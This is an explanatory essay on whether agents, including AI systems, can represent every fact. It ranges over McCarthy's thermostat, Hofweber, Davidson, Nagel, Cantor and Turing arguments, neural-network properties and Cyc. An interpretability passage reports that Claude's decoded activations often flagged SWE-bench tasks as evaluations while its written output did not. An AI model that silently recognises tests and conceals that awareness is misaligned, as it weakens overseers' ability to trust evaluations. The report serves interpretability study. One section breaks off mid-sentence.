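# Can an agent's representations capture all of reality? The question for AI systems

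## The two questions and the terms they need

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Every agent represents only part of the world, and philosophers have long asked whether there are parts it could never represent. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem whenever they decide what a machine must represent to act well.

A household thermostat is about the smallest example. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of AI research, described one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He argued that an observer may credit this device with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He meant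 this partly as a provocation to people who thought talk of machine beliefs was sloppy. He credited the thermostat with no other beliefs or goals, so it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

A representation is a state of an agent (a sentence, a percept, a pattern of numbers) that stands for some way the world could be. An encoding is a rule that maps states of the world to the agent's internal states. Let w be a complete state of the room and T(w) its temperature. Suppose someone has set the thermostat's dial to 20 degrees. Its encoding f(w) is then "too cold" when T(w) is below 19, "too hot" when T(w) is above 21, and "OK" otherwise. This rule maps a vast number of different room states to only three internal states. For example, an empty room at 12 degrees and a crowded one at 18 are both encoded as "too cold".

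The thermostat does its job anyway, because the differences it ignores don't matter to the job. Whenever f(w) = f(w′), the action that is best in w is also best in w′. More generally, an encoding is adequate for a purpose as long as it never merges two states of the world that require different actions.

The condition failed in McCarthy's own house. When the upstairs became too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there or the one on the hot-water reservoir was wrongly registering cold. Both were working, but a valve had stuck when the controller tried to shut off the flow of hot water. The system had no internal state for "the signal went out and nothing happened", so it could not distinguish a stuck valve from a working one. The household switched everything off until the whole house cooled, then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy noted that the heating system had the physical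 means to do the same and lacked only the knowledge.

The first question is whether the world contains facts that no description available to an agent can state. A thermostat, for example, has no state that could represent the battle of Waterloo. People have far richer representations, but it doesn't follow that they can represent everything.

The other question is whether an encoding that serves an agent's purposes counts as knowledge of the world. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat knows the room is too cold, even if someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since saying so might help whoever has to repair it. But he saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". He wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" "is a part of our language, not its."

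The two questions can have different answers. An agent might know hardly any facts even though its language can state all of them, while another might know very well the few things its representations cover. A more detailed vocabulary doesn't always help. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world, and McCarthy imagined a program whose ontology for fluids contained only the positions and velocities of molecules. Such a program couldn't use the information actually available about a cup of hot coffee, because looking at a cup doesn't reveal where its molecules are.

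### Four ways for a fact to be out of reach

People say that something "cannot be put into words" for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with the limits of representation. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber distinguishes the cases and uses grains of sand to illustrate two of them.

A fact can be expressible but unknowable. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, yet anyone can think that it was odd or that it was even, and one of those thoughts is true. OUPblog's *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* explains that knowing a fact, such as that mercury is toxic, requires both being able to represent it and having good enough reason to hold that the representation is correct. In the sand case, we can represent the fact but lack the reasons.

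No human being will ever state the distance from every grain of sand on Earth to every other grain. With about 10²⁴ grains there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, and reading out one distance a second would take more than 10⁴⁰ years. But each distance is an ordinary thing to state, and the whole fact is just a very long conjunction of them. Hofweber calls this fact de facto ineffable, meaning that only limits of time and memory keep us from stating it.

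There may also be facts that words cannot capture but another medium can. Hofweber says that something indescribable might be happening across the road, and he could still represent it in some way by taking a photograph. He sets photographs aside because his subject is conceptual representation, the kind that thoughts and sentences have. Photograph-like representations are harder to set aside with AI systems, since most of what goes on inside a neural network looks more like a photograph than like a sentence.

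A fact is completely ineffable, or ineffable in the strict sense, for a given kind of mind if that mind could not state or think it even with unlimited time and memory. Hofweber has a good reply to the worry that this idea refutes itself. An object about which nothing can truly be said would be paradoxical, because one could truly say that about it. But people might say many true things about an ineffable fact, including that they cannot state it. They just couldn't give an example of one.

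In *Ineffability*, Gäb (2020) distinguishes weak from strong ineffability. Something is weakly ineffable when a particular language has no sentence for it, and strongly ineffable when a mind cannot form the concepts that any such sentence would need. Classical Latin had no sentence about electrons, but physicists could add the vocabulary. Adding words would not help a mind that cannot form the concept. Gäb also warns against confusing either case with paradox. For example, no philosophy paper can correctly print the number one greater than the largest number ever printed in a philosophy paper, but anyone can say that number aloud.

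All of this depends on the kind of mind in question. Hofweber asks about human beings, and he admits that it isn't completely clear how to make "unlimited resources" precise. It is even less clear for machines, because a machine's memory is part of its design. A thermostat with the same sensor but unlimited memory could store every temperature it ever registered. An engineer could probably work out from that record when the heat was on, which the original three states didn't show, but nothing in the record would stand for the battle of Waterloo.

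### Where an AI system holds its representations

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given some text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which update each list using information from the others. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal constants, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text. Further training favours answers that people prefer or that pass some check. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so-called reasoning models generate and compare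 several outcomes before selecting a final answer.

A goal-seeking agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts. The action changes the environment, and the agent receives a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, given its situation and goal. Some agents also have a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. A world model lets an agent compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. The thermostat has a policy but no world model. Many current AI systems put a language model inside such a loop. The model's text serves as commands to other software, and the software's replies come back as more text.

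Such a system has representations in its inputs, its internal numbers and its output text, so a claim about what "the AI" can express may be true of only some of these.

An AI system's representations start from its data or sensors. McCarthy described a scene from a television camera as a 512 × 512 × 3 array of numbers, the intensities of three colours at each point. No single one of these 786,432 numbers represents a chair. The same scene can also be described as a list of regions or, at a further level, as a list of physical objects with their parts. The system can recover what the input leaves out only by inference. A model that learns from text alone also faces the problem of grounding, which is whether anything beyond the relations among its symbols connects them to the things they are about.

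Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally for a given input, and they are hard to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for turning the activations of Claude, the company's language model, into readable text. Early results suggest that activations and output can differ a good deal. MPT Solutions' *Claude Was Always Thinking Ahead. Now We Can Read It* describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a couplet. The text decoded from the model's middle layers contained the rhyme word, "rabbit", before the model had written the second line. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the decoded text described the task as an evaluation on 26% of problems, a rate that the model's written output did not reflect. The figure was under 1% in real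 conversations from users who had opted in.

A model generates the text of these readings, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* acknowledges that they are imperfect. Because the method puts activations into words, it can reveal only what words can express. If a network used a distinction that matched no human concept, the translation would presumably miss it or replace it with the nearest concept that has a name.

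The text output is the easiest of the three to inspect and the narrowest. It is a string of tokens, mostly in a human language, so it has whatever limits human languages have. Something might therefore shape a system's activations, and through them its behaviour, without the system being able to state it.

### Kant, Wittgenstein and Korzybski

Both questions are much older than computers. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space and time belong to the way people perceive objects and not to the objects as they exist independently. People can therefore know only appearances, and nothing of substance about "things in themselves". Science doesn't remove this limit, since on Kant's account it only discovers more about appearances. People can still think about things in themselves, so the limit is more on knowledge than on thought. There is very little consensus on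 what exactly the doctrine means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*. Some interpreters think Kant reduces bodies to human representations, and others deny that the doctrine is about what exists at all. Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, put the limit in language: "The limits of my language mean the limits of my world." He held that a sentence is a picture that shares its structure with the fact it depicts, and that nobody can draw a limit to thought itself, because that would take thinking on both sides of it. He also wrote that there is something inexpressible, which shows itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002), older interpreters accept that the book points to unsayable truths, while many newer ones think it leads readers away from that idea. Alfred Korzybski,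 a Polish-American engineer turned philosopher, wrote in 1933 that a map is not the territory it represents, but that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. For example, Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw both on the map and on the ground. His popularizer S. I. Hayakawa later added that no map represents all of its territory, as Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* shows. Korzybski's point bears on the second question, since it makes usefulness a sign of shared structure. The shared structure can be slight, though. A thermostat passes through "OK" on the way from "too cold" to "too hot", as the room does, but the two have little else in common.

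### The possible answers

The effability thesis, as Hofweber calls it, is the claim that no facts are beyond description. Given enough time and memory, people could think or state every fact. He thinks there is good but inconclusive reason to accept the thesis, and that accepting it leads to a form of idealism. If the thesis is true, people could in principle state any fact that a machine represents.

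Others hold that some facts are ineffable and that this matters. OUPblog's term for the resulting condition is deep ignorance. Someone who can ask a question but not answer it at least knows what they don't know, while someone who can't even ask it doesn't know that anything is missing, and so has reason to be modest about any attempt to understand the world as a whole. An AI system in this condition might perform well for a long time, until a distinction it couldn't draw began to affect its results.

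One can also grant that some facts are ineffable but deny that this makes any practical difference. On this view, an agent has to predict its experiences and act well, and missing a fact that affects neither does it no harm. The LessWrong essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* offers a theory of truth that fits this position, in which beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience, and assuming a territory behind experience is unnecessary. The essay is not about ineffable facts, but its theory leaves very little room for them.

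One commenter objected using the example of the Game of Life, a toy universe made of an N × N grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A list of N² binary digits for each time step describes that universe completely. An inhabitant could never write the list out, but could be very confident that it exists and that its entries obey the rules. The essay's author answered that the inhabitant would have inferred all this from inside the grid, so it would not have a view from outside. The commenter replied that this was his point, because the idea of a full description makes sense even though the inhabitants lack access to it.

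The commenter seems to be right in that exchange, but this doesn't refute the practical claim, because an idea can make sense and still have no bearing on what anyone should do. The practical claim is true only if the thermostat's condition holds for ineffable facts in general, meaning that no agent ever treats two situations that call for different actions as the same because it can't represent the difference. An agent would have trouble checking this about itself, since it would need the distinction it lacks to tell the two situations apart. It could notice that its actions kept failing, as McCarthy noticed that the upstairs was too hot, but it might still have no way to represent why.

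## A honeybee and an economic crisis: whether some facts are beyond minds like ours

A honeybee can represent where nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis. More time and memory wouldn't help, because a bee's mind isn't suited to facts of that kind. Hofweber uses the comparison to ask whether some facts are similarly beyond human minds. An alien or a god might be able to give examples of facts that no human could state or think, just as people can give examples of facts that are beyond the bee. The argument doesn't require the alien or god to exist, because any facts it could mention would be there whether or not anyone was around to mention them.

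There are several uninteresting senses in which people can't state a fact, and Hofweber has to set them aside before the comparison can show anything.

### What "beyond us" has to mean

Facts that are out of reach only because we lack time or memory, such as the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth, are merely de facto ineffable. Hofweber also sets aside limits that come from a person's point of view. If the thought "I am hungry now" had a content that only one person could think, and only at one moment, ineffable facts would be everywhere, but only because nobody can be someone else or live at another time. He therefore treats "I am hungry now", when he says it at noon, and "Hofweber is hungry at noon" as stating the same fact.

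Location is a harder case. Suppose that nobody can think about a particular object without some causal connection to it. Then nobody on Earth can think about a particular star whose light has not yet reached us, but someone with the same kind of mind who was closer to the star could. To separate such cases from facts that are beyond our kind of mind, Hofweber imagines a creature that can represent the fact in question and has also mastered our language. If it can tell us the fact, the fact was never beyond us in principle. He calls this the incommunicability test. Facts about the star fail it, because the creature could tell us its name for the star and we could use that name, much as people today refer to Socrates by way of others who referred to him. Hofweber therefore calls a fact ineffable only if it stays out of reach even when people may refer to any object they like.

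The creature could also lend us a predicate for a property we can't otherwise represent (Hofweber makes one up, "is wallereanesfsa"), and using it might be enough to represent the property, even if we didn't understand what we were saying. But if facts are also things, the creature could give us a name for an entire fact, and we could then say that the thing so named is true. People could express every fact this way, which Hofweber rightly finds too easy. He allows free names for ordinary objects, forbids them for facts and propositions, and leaves the question open for properties.

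He can leave it open because he thinks the serious worry is about structure. The standard way to describe the world is to say that an object has a property, as in "the coffee is cold". That form doesn't cover everything people already know. "The coffee is cold because someone left the window open" joins two whole sentences with "because", and it isn't clear how to say the same thing by ascribing one property to one object. Human languages have the word "because", so people can state this fact. But if describing reality takes more than the simplest form, there may be further forms that human minds lack, and a fact that required one of them would be structurally ineffable. A borrowed name wouldn't help, because a name only fills a place in a form the speaker already has.

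### Reasons to expect such facts

Human minds evolved to cope with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some good to eat and some dangerous. Hofweber sees no reason why a mind that developed under those pressures should be able to represent everything, and he cites the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor in support. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, credits Chomsky with the thought that anyone who denies such limits is attributing angelic powers to human beings. The philosopher Colin McGinn has proposed that philosophy makes no progress because of limits in the human mind, although Hofweber points out that it isn't clear whether McGinn means limits on what people can represent or on what they can understand. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because physicists can describe electrons even though natural selection didn't prepare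 anyone to do so.

The argument from analogy compares people to the honeybee. Hofweber pictures a ladder on which each creature can represent more facts than the creatures below it. No creature on the ladder can give an example of a fact it can't represent, so the fact that people can't give one is no evidence that they are at the top.

The bee is a slightly awkward example, though, because it may not have thoughts at all. Its internal states may carry information about the nectar as a thermometer's reading does about the temperature, without being true or false. In that case, the difference between bees and people might be a single threshold, with nothing comparable above it. (The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view because he thinks minds capable of any computation can differ only in speed and memory.) Hofweber replies that this makes no difference, since the alien could still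 have thoughts that people can't have, as well as higher forms of representation. That is possible, but the bee comparison was meant to show that it is likely, and it gives less support for that if bees have no thoughts.

Thomas Nagel's version, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), avoids this problem. Nagel imagines people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They talk, have concepts, and hold many true beliefs, but they will never be able to conceive of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof in arithmetic. He then imagines people who stand to us as we stand to these permanent nine-year-olds. It seems at least possible that they could conceive of things that we never could.

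Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that by things people could "never" conceive, Nagel means things they could grasp only if their minds improved so dramatically that they no longer counted as the same kind of people. This excludes ideas that someone merely hasn't had yet. A person who has never seen snow, for example, may be unable to conceive of snow falling, but can learn to.

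Hofweber's other main argument is about coincidence. If people can represent every fact, then the facts that obtain and the facts that human minds can represent are exactly the same. Those look like two very different things, and it would be odd for them to match exactly for no reason. That the world shapes human minds explains why people often represent it correctly, but it doesn't explain why they would leave nothing out. An explanation in the other direction would do better. If the world somehow came from human minds, it would be no surprise that those minds could represent all of it. But this is a form of idealism, and Hofweber thinks it is false, since there were electrons long before there were people. Without any other explanation, he says, we should expect a mismatch. (He also gives an argument from counting, on which there are more facts than finite sentences to state them.)

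### Davidson on untranslatable truths

Donald Davidson's essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" rejects the claim that different groups of people might have conceptual schemes so different that nobody could translate one into the other. A common answer to what makes something a conceptual scheme is that it is a set of beliefs that fits reality. Davidson argued that saying beliefs fit reality is just a metaphorical way of saying they are true. A scheme wholly different from ours would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".

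Davidson didn't think it made sense to call a sentence true but untranslatable, because he thought we have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. On Tarski's approach, an account of truth for German has to yield, for each German sentence, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half gives the condition in our own words. If a sentence is untranslatable, nobody can write the second half, and Davidson thought that the claim that the sentence is true then had no content.

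Nagel regarded this as idealism in disguise, because it makes what exists depend on what we could conceive. He thought his opponents wrongly assume that general ideas such as existence and truth extend no further than our ideas of particular kinds of things that could exist or be true. His example of the nine-year-olds is a good reason to agree. One of them could correctly suspect that there are truths nobody like him will ever grasp, and another who used Davidson's argument to show that this suspicion makes no sense would be mistaken.

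Edward is not satisfied with Nagel's reply. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but Davidson already knew he was departing from the natural view, and Nagel never discusses Davidson's reason for doing so, the one from Tarski. Edward compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people intuitively believe they have free will.

He also thinks the two positions are compatible, and he shows this with the example of a child watching a game of chess. One player resigns because the other could force checkmate in four moves. The players try to explain how, but the child can't follow, and tests show that this child never will, except in simple positions. The explanation uses only words the child knows, like "king" and "move", so the child isn't missing any concept. A person's language can therefore express some truths that the person can't understand.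 Davidson can admit that superior beings know such truths and still maintain that everything they say can be translated into our language.

This is a good point about Davidson, but the child is a poor model of the bee. Forcing mate in four moves involves a finite number of variations, and with unlimited time and memory the child could presumably check them all, so the example is more like the grains of sand. The nine-year-olds are a harder case for Davidson. He could say that their language can express Maxwell's equations because someone could add the necessary words to it. But then a language could express the equations even if none of its speakers could ever understand them, and it is hard to see how that would help the speakers.

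### Whether an ineffable structure makes sense

Filcheva also thinks the idea is incoherent, at least for missing structure, but her argument relies on the concept of a thing, the most general concept people have, rather than on translation. A thing in this sense is anything that an ordinary subject-predicate statement could describe as being one way or another. Numbers, events, properties and languages are all things.

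Suppose that aliens have a true sentence whose structure no human being can grasp. The sentence could be about a familiar sort of thing, such as a physical object that the aliens call E. We can write the sentence as E\*\*\*B, where the asterisks stand for the part we can't follow. Since E names a physical object, we can infer that at least one physical object exists. Logicians call this step existential generalisation, and Filcheva argues that it is legitimate only from sentences that ascribe a property to something or relate it to something else. The aliens' sentence must therefore have one of those forms, both of which we know.

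Alternatively, the sentence is about something that is not an object, a property, an event, or anything else people have a category for. In that case, there can't be any subject-predicate truths about it, because if there were, it would be an object or a property, and the first half of the argument would apply. But if there are no such truths about it, it isn't a thing even in the most general sense. This contradicts the hypothesis that there is some thing about which these strange truths hold.

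The first half seems to me...

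## Counting descriptions: properties that no finite text can name

Hofweber's counting argument, which he gives alongside the honeybee example, does not rely on superior beings. Every description anyone could write is a finite string of symbols, and there are more things to describe than there are finite strings. Both collections are infinite, so "more" has to be defined carefully.

An alphabet of 100 characters, with letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space, gives 100 strings of one character, 10,000 of two, and 100ⁿ of n. If shorter strings come before longer ones, and strings of the same length are in alphabetical order, every possible text has a numbered place in a single list. For example, the word "bee" is among the first 1,010,100 entries, which are the strings of one, two or three characters. Most entries are gibberish, but each entry that describes something describes one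 thing, so the things that have descriptions also fit into a list. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits into a list like this.

No list can contain all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which are decimals that may go on forever, such as 0.3333…. Given any list of them, we can build a new number by going down the diagonal. Its nth digit is 5, unless the nth number on the list has a 5 in its nth place, in which case it is 4. If the list begins 0.1415…, 0.7500…, 0.3333…, the new number begins 0.545…. It differs from the first number on the list in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on, so it is nowhere on the list. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, published this diagonal argument in 1891.

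His argument also works for sets. Suppose each member z of a collection is matched with some set f(z) of members. Let D be the set of all members z that are not in their own f(z). D differs from every f(z), because z is in D exactly when it is not in f(z). So any collection has more subsets than members.

If descriptions fit into a list and real numbers don't, nearly all real numbers have no description. Schwarz, in *On the cardinality of worlds*, gives the example of a dart thrown at a continuous dartboard. The dart's centre could land on any point, and English doesn't have enough sentences to express each possibility separately. Hofweber uses a simpler case. For each real number, there is a separate fact that it is a real number, so there are more of these facts than sentences to state them.

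### Numbers that a machine can write down

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, provided one way to make the word "description" precise. He called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal. The machine looks at one square of a paper tape at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. Its condition and the symbol on the square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, moves one square along, or changes condition. A finite table contains all of these rules, so the table describes the number the machine prints.

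Turing also gave a way to turn each table into a whole number. For a machine with four conditions that prints 010101… forever, the number is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Whole numbers can be listed, so the computable numbers can be too. The computable numbers include π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, but almost all real numbers are uncomputable.

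No machine can produce the list of computable numbers. If one could, it could also change the nth digit of the nth number, for every n, and so compute a number that isn't on the list, which is a contradiction. To produce the list, a machine would have to exclude the tables whose machines stop printing digits at some point, even if they go on running. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every table, whether it is one of these.

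No tester can determine, for every number, whether the corresponding machine prints digits forever. Suppose one could. We could then build a machine H that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the Rth number that passes, it calculates the first R digits that the corresponding machine prints and writes down the Rth. Every test and calculation ends, so H never gets stuck. But H has a number of its own, K. The tester can't fail K, because H prints digits forever. It can't pass K either, because to work out its next digit, H would first have to work out that same digit, and it would get stuck.

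A number can be defined exactly even though no machine can compute it. One example is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if n is the code number of a machine that prints forever, and 0 otherwise. Turing thought that, as far as anyone knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but not by one uniform method, and they would eventually need an essentially new one. A computer program could contain the definition and still be unable to produce all the digits, so a machine can describe more than it can compute.

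### Models in which everything has a definition

It is tempting to repeat the count one level up and conclude that some real numbers are not even definable. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the math-tea argument, since one might hear it over tea in a mathematics department. (They report that Hamkins's eight-year-old son was unimpressed: "tell me any number, and I'll tell you a description of it!" His offer was safe, because anyone who tells him a number has already described it.)

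The argument works if we first fix what the definitions may refer to. Suppose we can say only which of two points on a line is further left. Then no point is definable, because sliding the whole line along keeps the points in the same order. If we may also add and multiply, the definable numbers are exactly the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. With the whole numbers, sines and exponentials as well, we can define more. Any fixed structure of this kind allows only countably many definitions, so most real numbers have no definition in it.

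The diagonal argument fails when definitions may use all of mathematics, which in practice means the language of set theory. The argument needs a table that pairs each definition with the number it defines. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory*, explains why set theory can't express this pairing. If it could, it could also express truth, since a sentence σ is true exactly when the formula "σ, and x has no members" defines the empty set. But Tarski proved that a language this rich can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence amounting to "this sentence is not true".

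So the math-tea argument has no valid version inside set theory, and its conclusion can be false there. A model of set theory is a collection of objects, with a relation of membership among them, that satisfies the standard axioms. Hamkins and colleagues show that if the axioms are consistent, they have models in which every object, including every real number, has a definition, meaning a formula that it alone satisfies. They start with a model in which a formula puts all the objects in order, and discard every object that has no definition. If the original model had objects of some definable kind, the first of them in the order was itself definable, so it remains. The smaller collection therefore satisfies the same sentences as the original, including all the axioms, and every object in it has a definition.

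Seen from outside, this model contains only countably many objects. The sentence "the real numbers are uncountable" is still true in the model, because it is a theorem of set theory. There is no contradiction, since in the model the sentence means only that the model contains no list of all its real numbers, and such a list can exist outside it. Hamkins proves that every countable model of set theory can be extended to a model of this kind.

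Hamkins and colleagues conclude that the math-tea argument proves only that if a model has access to a map from definable numbers to their definitions, some of its numbers are undefinable. That is enough for many purposes. Someone who studies a machine from outside can fix its language, say what each expression stands for, and then show by counting that the language can't name everything. Nobody can do this for everything human beings could ever define, so the argument doesn't prove that some number is beyond human definition. Turing's result doesn't have this limitation, because "computable" has an ordinary mathematical definition. Even in the models where every real number is definable, almost all real numbers are uncomputable.

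### Names for free

Hofweber replies differently to the counting argument. He is concerned with facts that people could not state even if they could refer to any object they liked. Real numbers are objects, so "That is a real number" can state a different fact for each number, just as "she is hungry" can state a different fact for each person. On this understanding, more objects mean more facts that people can state, and he says that arguments of this type "won't get off the ground".

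The reply depends on the free names. Hofweber himself notes that words like "that" don't seem to help much with real numbers, since nobody can point at one. An alien might give us a name for a number that has no description. We could learn as many of its digits as we had patience for, but never enough to single it out. Still, this doesn't look like the worry about the honeybee, because we know what sort of thing the alien is talking about and only lack a finite way to say which one.

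Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, accepts that free names answer the objection that there are uncountably many properties and only countably many expressions. But he thinks Hofweber, whose internalism requires our present language to be able to express every property, has a different problem, which can arise from a single missing predicate. A community's language might be like ours but lack one basic word, such as "quark". Hofweber suggests that its members could still express the property of being a quark, as the property of fitting the theory that introduces the word. But a theory may have infinitely many axioms. If the community has the extra vocabulary, a single sentence can often replace them, roughly "all the axioms of this theory are true", but Schindler points out that for some theories no finite replacement exists, even with extra vocabulary.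 He claims only that this shifts the burden of proof to the internalist, not that it refutes internalism.

### A neural network's internal states

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, apply the counting argument to language models. At a given point in its computation, a network has a list of activations, and each possible list is a state. They treat a property as a set of states. One property might be the set of states in which the model represents Paris, and another the set in which a feature related to refusing requests is active. If activations are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, so by Cantor's argument there are uncountably many properties. Descriptions in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code are finite strings, and there are only countably many of those. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no description.

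The earlier difficulty about definitions applies here too. Pierucci and colleagues assume a function that maps each description to the property it denotes, but set theory can't express that function for the whole language of mathematics. They could avoid this by fixing a more limited language in advance. More importantly, they concede that a real network stores each activation with finite precision, so it has some finite number N of states and 2ᴺ properties. Anyone could, in principle, describe a property by listing its members, so the remaining question is how long the descriptions have to be.

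Describing a property can take a lot of text even for a system as small as three activations of 8 bits each. Each activation has 256 possible values, so together they have 256³ = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 states. We can specify any property by going through the states in a fixed order and writing 1 for each state that has the property and 0 for each that doesn't. This takes 16,777,216 bits, or 2 megabytes, about the size of a plain text file of 350,000 words. The number of properties, 2 to the power 16,777,216, has more than five million digits.

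Some properties have much shorter descriptions. "The first activation is greater than the second" takes eight words and picks out 8,355,840 states. To see how rare this is, let n be 16,777,216 and count the descriptions that save more than ten bits, which means that they have at most n − 11 bits. There are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1

of these. Each describes at most one property, and there are 2ⁿ properties, so the share that can be shortened this much is less than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ / 2ⁿ = 1/1024, or fewer than one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than twenty bits. The choice of language makes no difference to the count. Someone could design a language with a very short name for a favourite property, but the name would use up a short string that could have described something else.

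Allowing a description to make some mistakes hardly helps. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each holds 24,000 bits. A standard bound on coin-tossing shows that for nearly every property, no description of that length sorts more than 53% of the states correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Real numbers are much easier to approximate, since a few digits give the dart's position to within the width of a hair.

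But a typical property of these three activations is ineffable only in the way that the distances between grains of sand are, because a person with enough time could read out the 16.8 million bits. For larger networks this is physically impossible, since 34 activations of 8 bits already have more states than the observable universe has atoms (around 10⁸⁰). Hofweber's definition allows unlimited time and memory, though, so when the number of states is finite, the argument establishes only de facto ineffability.

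### Properties that a network uses

Typical properties are also unlikely to matter to anything. Pierucci and colleagues say that most of these sets are arbitrary divisions of the space of states. They reserve the word "representation" for structures that reliably track some regularity and take part in the network's computation.

Suppose a later neuron multiplies each of the three activations by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the three weights and the threshold have 8 bits each, 32 bits specify the neuron completely. Neurons of this kind can therefore detect at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different properties, which is a vanishingly small share of all possible properties of the three activations.

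The same reasoning applies to a whole network. If its later layers draw a yes-or-no distinction among the states of an earlier one, then the weights of the later layers, together with the rules for running them, describe that distinction. In a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, these weights take up at most 140 gigabytes. This is far too much for anyone to read, but tiny compared with the 2²⁷² bits that a typical property of just 34 activations would need. So every distinction that a network computes has a finite description, which is usually extremely short compared with what a typical property would need.

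The properties a network uses can all be describable even though very few properties are. This would be extremely unlikely if training chose properties at random, but training only adjusts weights, so it can only produce distinctions that some setting of the weights computes.

People may still not understand these distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues separate designating an internal structure, which takes only a label or a procedure for finding it, from interpreting it in human concepts. An engineer with the weights can sort any state by whether it has a property, yet she may have no idea what the states that have it share. A shorter description wouldn't necessarily help her. The neuron above takes only four numbers to specify, but she may have no word for what it detects.

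## Cyc: the attempt to write down everyday knowledge

Neural networks learn their distinctions in training. For several decades, the main alternative in AI was for people to write down, in formal logic, what a machine needed to know. Douglas Lenat took this approach further than anyone else. In 1984 he started Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"), a project to state the common sense that nearly every adult has and that encyclopedias leave out.

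*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of everyday knowledge. People can't eat while asleep. Other people's noses are usually visible, but their hearts aren't. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Writers leave such things out because readers already know them, so a machine that doesn't know them will misread ordinary text. In "the box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, while in "the pen is in the box" it is probably for writing. Readers work this out from the usual sizes of boxes and pens, which neither sentence mentions.

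### What an assertion looked like

Cyc's staff wrote its assertions by hand in a logical language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children as

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that x loves y whenever x is a person and y's parent.

An example of how Cyc's rules work together is a man who sees his daughter take her first step. The description doesn't say whether he is smiling, so the program assumes that he isn't and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so he loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the program concludes that he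 is smiling, and the chain of steps explains why.

Every link in that chain has exceptions. Builders of earlier systems gave each rule a numerical certainty, then ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would override another. Lenat dropped most of these numbers. Cyc treats assertions as true by default, sometimes with a note that one is less likely than another, and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

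Defaults were not enough, because some rules fail systematically. You can't see anyone's nose in the dark, and a surgeon can see a patient's heart. Lenat's team placed each assertion in one or more contexts, or "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. One context assumes adequate light and healthy, sighted adults. Another assumes total darkness, so "you cannot see anything" is true there without contradicting the rule about noses. To use an assertion from one context in another, Cyc must also import the assumptions that the two don't share. By 1995 the system had hundreds of contexts, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and driving a car.

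### How large it grew and what it could do

By 1995, after a person-century of work, Cyc contained about a million handwritten assertions about 100,000 basic concepts. The staff prioritized speed, so they tended to write few assertions and didn't worry about an occasional redundant one. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons" would have added another million assertions. The staff instead wrote a single rule that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a special case of the other.

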